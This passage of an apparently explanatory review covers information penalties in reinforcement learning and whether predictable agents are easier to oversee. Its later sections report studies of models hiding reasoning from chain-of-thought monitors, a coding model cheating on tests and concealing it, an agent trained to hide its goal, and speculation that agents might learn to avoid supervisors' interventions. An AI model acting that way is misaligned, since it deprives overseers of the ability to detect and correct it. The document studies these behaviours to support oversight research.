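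Berseth and colleagues also combined SMiRL with task rewards, weighting the two terms to have a similar size. Agents trained on both learned to walk faster and with fewer falls than agents trained on the task reward alone. They expect this to work when unpredictable events such as falling are also bad for the task. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied the same idea to energy pricing. The best weight after tuning was about 0.12, and energy use became steadier than with PPO alone. That weight depends on the scale of both rewards, so it can't be used to choose a weight for other tasks. Both projects used the charge to help an agent learn a task that already favours stability, which is the easiest case for such a charge.

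### The cost to exploration

A task reward can get an agent to leave a dark room only if the agent has already found some of that reward. Until then, unfamiliar states mostly bring larger penalties. In HauntedHouse, SMiRL did not explore enough to find the safe room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new locations. A novelty bonus also improved SMiRL's gait on the treadmill, but made no difference on the cliff or the pedestal, where it already did well.

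Rewards for novelty and predictability can work together because the novelty bonus compares a state with everything the agent has seen during training, whereas SMiRL compares it only with the current episode. The agent can try a new routine in each episode and still prefer routines that soon become predictable. Eysenbach and colleagues' proposal to save bits only when updating the policy would separate the two goals in a similar way.

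Jarne Ornia and colleagues think that exploration is less of a problem for PARL. Their theory assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy, but the agent may still not reach some states during training. They also argue that the entropy estimates are noisy early in training, which encourages exploration. But the errors are also biased, because they overstate the charge for unfamiliar states. Their code includes a more direct remedy, which is to leave out the charge for a while at the start of training.

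### Acting without observations

An agent that needs little from each observation should cope better when some are missing. RPC's theoretical guarantees are too weak to establish this, so Eysenbach and colleagues tested it on two simulated robots by deleting each observation with probability p. The latent dynamics model replaced each missing observation with a predicted representation. At p = 0.9 the robot received one observation in ten on average, and at p = 1 it ran entirely open-loop.

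The experiment compared RPC with a recurrent bottleneck agent and with ordinary policies that used a separately trained model to fill in missing observations. All the agents did about equally well with complete observations, and RPC did better than the others when a larger share of observations was missing. This supports training the policy and the model together, since the ordinary policies had models too. But none of the agents had trained with missing observations. Training an ordinary agent that way is the obvious remedy, and the experiment doesn't show whether RPC would do better than such an agent.

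The budget was 0.1 bits per observation for HalfCheetah and 3 bits for the Walker. This thirtyfold difference between two running robots suggests that a designer would have to search for a suitable budget on each new task.

Eysenbach and colleagues then used open-loop control to reuse what RPC had learned. They trained RPC to push an object to different places with a robot arm, using a representation of three numbers. The new tasks were pressing a button, opening a drawer and pushing an object past a wall. For each task, a search algorithm looked for one or two starting representations that earned a high reward. The policy and the model ran from each one for 75 or 100 steps without new observations from the environment.

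RPC learned all three tasks faster than soft actor-critic (SAC) trained from scratch, although SAC eventually overtook it. It also beat an untrained copy of RPC and an agent that kept repeating one action. The comparison with SAC is uneven because the search had to find at most six numbers, while SAC had to train whole networks. RPC had also trained on pushing beforehand, and none of its competitors had. The results show that RPC's representations are reusable, but an uncompressed agent with the same training and an equally small representation might have done as well.

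### Attacks, heavier bodies and slippery ground

The remaining tests used the Ant. In one, an adversary searched for the small change to the robot's physical state that would most lower the policy's expected return. Eysenbach and colleagues repeated the search from 20 states for each policy. The policy that used 0.3 bits per observation withstood larger changes than the uncompressed policy, which was most vulnerable just before the robot's feet left the ground.

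In another test, the adversary altered the robot's observations at every step of the episode, rather than disturbing the robot itself. Policies that used fewer bits earned higher returns. The attacks flipped over robots that used 3 bits or more, while those that used fewer stayed upright. This fits the theory well, since an adversary that controls the observations can influence the actions only through the encoder. However, the adversary took just three gradient steps for each observation. A noisy encoder can make such gradients less useful to the adversary without making the policy much safer, so an adversary that took more steps might have succeeded more often.

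Eysenbach and colleagues also made the Ant heavier or reduced its friction, without retraining the policies. Over five training runs, compressed policies generalised better to both changes than an uncompressed policy. They found a trade-off between performance and robustness when they compared budgets of 0.3 and 3 bits. They accept that policies with few bits will often get less reward on the task they trained on, and think this is probably unavoidable.

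Eysenbach and colleagues tested much larger changes in mass and friction than earlier research had, because ordinary agents already coped with the smaller ones. Compression's advantage may therefore matter only in fairly extreme conditions. The researchers present compression as a simple way to get some robustness, without claiming it is the best, and did not compare it with methods designed for robustness.

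The closest thing to an independent check is a test by You and colleagues that used lighter robots instead of heavier ones. RPC kept a slightly larger share of its return than SAC did, but it started from a lower return on most of those tasks.

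## Whether an agent that predicts itself is predictable to an overseer

If an agent's behaviour takes few bits to predict, people should find the agent easier to anticipate, monitor and correct. Jarne Ornia and colleagues make this case for robots that work among people. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a robot no incentive to move in ways that others can forecast, so the robot is harder to work alongside and could cause accidents. They accept that predictability is not always desirable. They also use a narrow definition, in which an agent is predictable if standard inference algorithms can easily predict its next state from its past states. A person who has just walked into the room has not seen those states and may expect something quite different.

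### Whose model makes the predictions

The average number of bits an observer needs to describe an agent's behaviour is the entropy of that behaviour plus the KL divergence from it to the observer's model. PARL lowers the entropy. But PARL and robust predictable control (RPC) train only the agent's own model, so they don't directly lower the KL divergence to anyone else's model.

Suppose a car accelerates and brakes on a fixed schedule that someone drew up by tossing a coin 1,000 times. The entropy rate of the car's behaviour is zero, because a model that has memorised the schedule predicts every step correctly. But a pedestrian who doesn't know the schedule still gets one bit of surprise at every step.

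PARL at least predicts things that an observer can see, such as positions and speeds. RPC's model predicts representations inside the agent, and the penalty stays the same if the encoder and the model switch together to another code for the same information. The objective therefore does not favour a code that a person could read.

Saanum and colleagues point out that SPAC rewards the agent for using its actions to signal to its transformer sequence model what it will do next. For example, a robot might twitch one joint before a complicated manoeuvre, and the model can learn to predict the whole manoeuvre from the twitch. A bystander couldn't do the same, at least until they had watched enough manoeuvres to learn what the twitch meant.

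A fixed predictor makes such codes harder to establish. LZ-SAC's compressor, LZ4, never learns, so the agent can influence it only through a short window of past actions, and an overseer can run the same program. But LZ4 can compress some sequences that wouldn't seem simple to a person, such as an exact repeat of a long, irregular sequence that nobody would remember.

No one appears to have tested whether people can predict a robot's behaviour better when it was trained with RPC, PARL or SPAC than when it was trained without a penalty for bits. The entropy rates that Jarne Ornia and colleagues report come from the model that trained with the agent. In the closest thing to an outside test, You and colleagues compressed recorded movements with bzip2, but the agents they compared differed greatly in ability. A better test would record agents that were trained with and without the penalty but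 earn similar returns, and ask people to predict the next few seconds of each recording.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

Some roboticists put a model of the human observer into the objective. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties:

- Predictable motion matches what an observer would expect, given the robot's goal.
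- Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently.

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, a longer account of this work, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) assume that people expect efficient movement. They model this expectation by giving each movement a probability proportional to exp(−C), where C is a cost such as path length. Up to a constant, C is the movement's code length in nats under the observer's model. Choosing the movement with the lowest C therefore amounts to penalizing bits under the observer's model instead of the agent's own. Dragan and Srinivasa say that a key challenge is finding the C that each observer has in mind.

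The same model predicts how an observer will guess the goal. Suppose a robot's hand starts equally far from a green cup and a red cup. The cups are 40 cm apart, and the hand is 60 cm from the line between them. The observer initially considers both cups equally likely to be the goal, assumes the robot will finish each movement by the shortest path, and thinks an extra 10 cm makes a movement about 2.7 times less likely. If the hand heads straight for the green cup, the observer is 75% sure of the goal when the hand is halfway there. If the hand swings out 15 cm further to the green side, the observer is 91% sure at the halfway point. But the whole movement is then 6 cm longer, and describing it to someone who already knows the goal takes 0.9 more bits.

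A penalty based on the observer's model would favour the direct path, which is more predictable but less legible. Dragan and Srinivasa found this conflict between predictability and legibility in experiments with novice users, who watched a simulated point, a two-armed robot and a person. Some unpredictability was often necessary to convey the goal, but too much confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing. Their planner therefore limits how much a legible movement can differ from the expected one.

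### Saving bits can hide the goal

In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained an agent, Alice, to reach whichever of two goals carried a reward in that episode. They added β·I(A;G|S) to her objective, where I(A;G|S) is the information her action gives about the goal when the state is known, which InfoBot also penalises. This term rewards Alice for revealing the goal when β is positive and penalises her for it when β is negative.

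In a 5×5 grid with the goals in the two top corners, Alice learned under the penalty to go straight up and turn only when she had to. This hid the goal for as long as possible without lengthening her route. With a positive β, her first step usually revealed the goal. Strouse and colleagues also trained a second agent, Bob, who could see Alice's moves but not the goal. Bob took about 30% longer to reach it when Alice had learned to hide it than when she had learned to reveal it. Bob's results with an ordinary Alice were closer to those with the revealing one, so the penalty accounts for most of the difference.

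Alice would also give up reward to hide the goal. In a second game, she could open the correct door with a nearby key that fitted only that door, or with a master key on a longer route. Without a penalty, she always took the nearby key, and Bob reached the door first or at the same time in nearly every episode. With the penalty, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob did much worse in those runs.

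Hiding the goal made Alice's next step easier to predict. For someone who knows her position but not her goal, the uncertainty about her next action is

H(A|S) = I(A;G|S) + H(A|S,G).

The penalty reduces the first term on the right. If the second stays the same, a bystander can predict Alice's next step better but learns less from it about where she is going. An overseer who wants to stop an agent before it reaches the wrong goal needs the information that this penalty removes.

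Even without the penalty, an overseer may be unable to infer the agent's goal. Strouse and colleagues point out that mutual information is an upper limit on what an observer can infer, and an observer with limited abilities may infer far less. Bob had also trained by watching the same Alice, which a human overseer may not be able to do.

### Regular mistakes and rare events

Predictable behaviour can still be wrong. A delivery robot that crosses against the same red light every morning has an entropy rate near zero.

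An average charge also reveals little about rare situations. Suppose an agent departs from its usual behaviour once in a million steps, and its model gives this a probability of one in a million. The event adds 20 bits but raises the average by only 0.00002 bits per step, too little to notice in a bitrate. A charge can even make behaviour in rare situations worse, as it did for the agent in the earlier two-state example, which often took the wrong action in the rare state. PARL's guarantee assumes that the learned model is nearly correct for every state and action, but the model trains only on what the agent has experienced.

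A regular routine helps an overseer notice changes. If a robot takes the same path every day, a swerve stands out.

It is less clear that an agent penalised for the bits it uses would be easier to correct. PARL penalises all unpredictable changes in the state, including those a supervisor causes by intervening unexpectedly. An agent that learned to switch off moving obstacles would have the same reason to avoid the supervisor. An RPC agent could instead leave the supervisor's signals out of its representation, unless responding to them earned enough reward. Both predictions follow from the objectives, but no one appears to have tested them.

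### Reasoning that outsiders can check

The evidence is better for language models, because researchers have measured how well people and other models can follow their reasoning. In an early example, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

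Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, or prover, against a smaller verifier that learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect solutions in its other role. After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as they could judge the starting model's. The helpful prover was also much more accurate than the starting model, though less accurate than a model trained only to give correct answers.

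Training worked with verifiers that had between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. The verifier judged correctness rather than predicting behaviour, so this is only indirect evidence about agents that predict themselves.

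Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) address self-prediction more directly in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They study monitors, which are language models that read another model's reasoning and predict something about its output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. A practical monitor's accuracy differs from an ideal monitor's by at most √(2ε), where ε is at most the sum of two errors. The first is the KL divergence from the model's true behaviour to the behaviour the monitor expects. The second is the monitor's error in recognising cheating when it knows the output.

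The KL divergence is zero when a model monitors itself. This explains an earlier finding that a model trained to hide its reasoning in a code is its own best monitor. Anwar and colleagues expect the other error to matter more in today's models, because these are not very good at reasoning in hidden codes.

A model's reasoning can also become less useful to a monitor even when training does not penalise that reasoning. On mathematics and on translating theorems into the proof language Lean, Anwar and colleagues found that monitors became much less accurate when the model trained on task reward alone. Their accuracy fell further when the reward included the monitor's approval. On a coding task, a judge gave the reasoning of the model trained on task reward alone 4.0 out of 4 for readability but 0.8 for completeness.

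### Penalties on length and content

Length penalties are one of the main ways to make reasoning models more efficient, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) warned that shorter reasoning could make misbehaviour easier to hide.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested a length penalty directly. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with a penalty that applied only to correct answers, and another language model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability combined:

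| Test questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (general) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The scores fell on all three, but not by much given that the average trace on GPQA-Diamond shrank from 71 sentences to 24. These scores don't measure whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour. In a separate analysis, Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer. The share of traces with at least one such passage fell from 42% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance.

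*OwlSight* (2026) reports a milder effect from a different kind of shortening. The researchers edited finished traces to remove redundant reasoning but kept the answers and key logical steps. Their trained monitor did only moderately worse overall, and its score for detecting hallucinations fell only from 89.1 to 89.0 out of 100. By contrast, when a model is trained under a length penalty, no editor chooses what to keep, and the reward does not favour keeping reasoning that only a monitor needs.

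Rewarding informative reasoning can undo some of the damage done by shortening it. Anwar and colleagues further trained the GPT-OSS model that had learned to reason more briefly, this time with a reward for I(O;Z|X), the information that the reasoning Z carries about the output O beyond what the prompt X reveals. On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. The reward acts mostly on the least informative traces, and the recovery rose to 61% when the researchers counted only the worst of four traces per question.

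A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code between its reasoning and its output. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. They tested the penalty on a coding model that cheated 86% of the time and had learned to hide it, so that a monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. With the information reward alone, the monitor caught 55% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20% of honest solutions. Adding the penalty lowered these figures to 37% and 4%. The rate of cheating fell from 86% to 11% with the reward alone, and to 27% with the penalty added.

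These experiments include a test of prediction by outsiders, which is missing for robots. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, two separate monitors read part of a model's reasoning and predicted whether its response would be safe. Rewarding information raised balanced accuracy from 61% to 70% for one monitor and from 64% to 75% for the other (guessing would score 50%). *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a similar design, with three fixed monitors that are separate from the model that judges responses during reinforcement learning.

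No one appears to have run such a test on Massoli and colleagues' penalty, which penalizes each token of reasoning according to how improbable it is under a frozen language model. The frozen model is an outside predictor, so the penalty should discourage private codes. But it could also discourage a model from stating that it is about to cheat on a coding test, since that sentence may incur one of the largest penalties in the trace.

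The usual KL penalty for diverging from an earlier model might keep reasoning readable by holding it close to ordinary text. Anwar and colleagues' experiments don't settle this, because their penalty applies only to the output and leaves the reasoning free to change.
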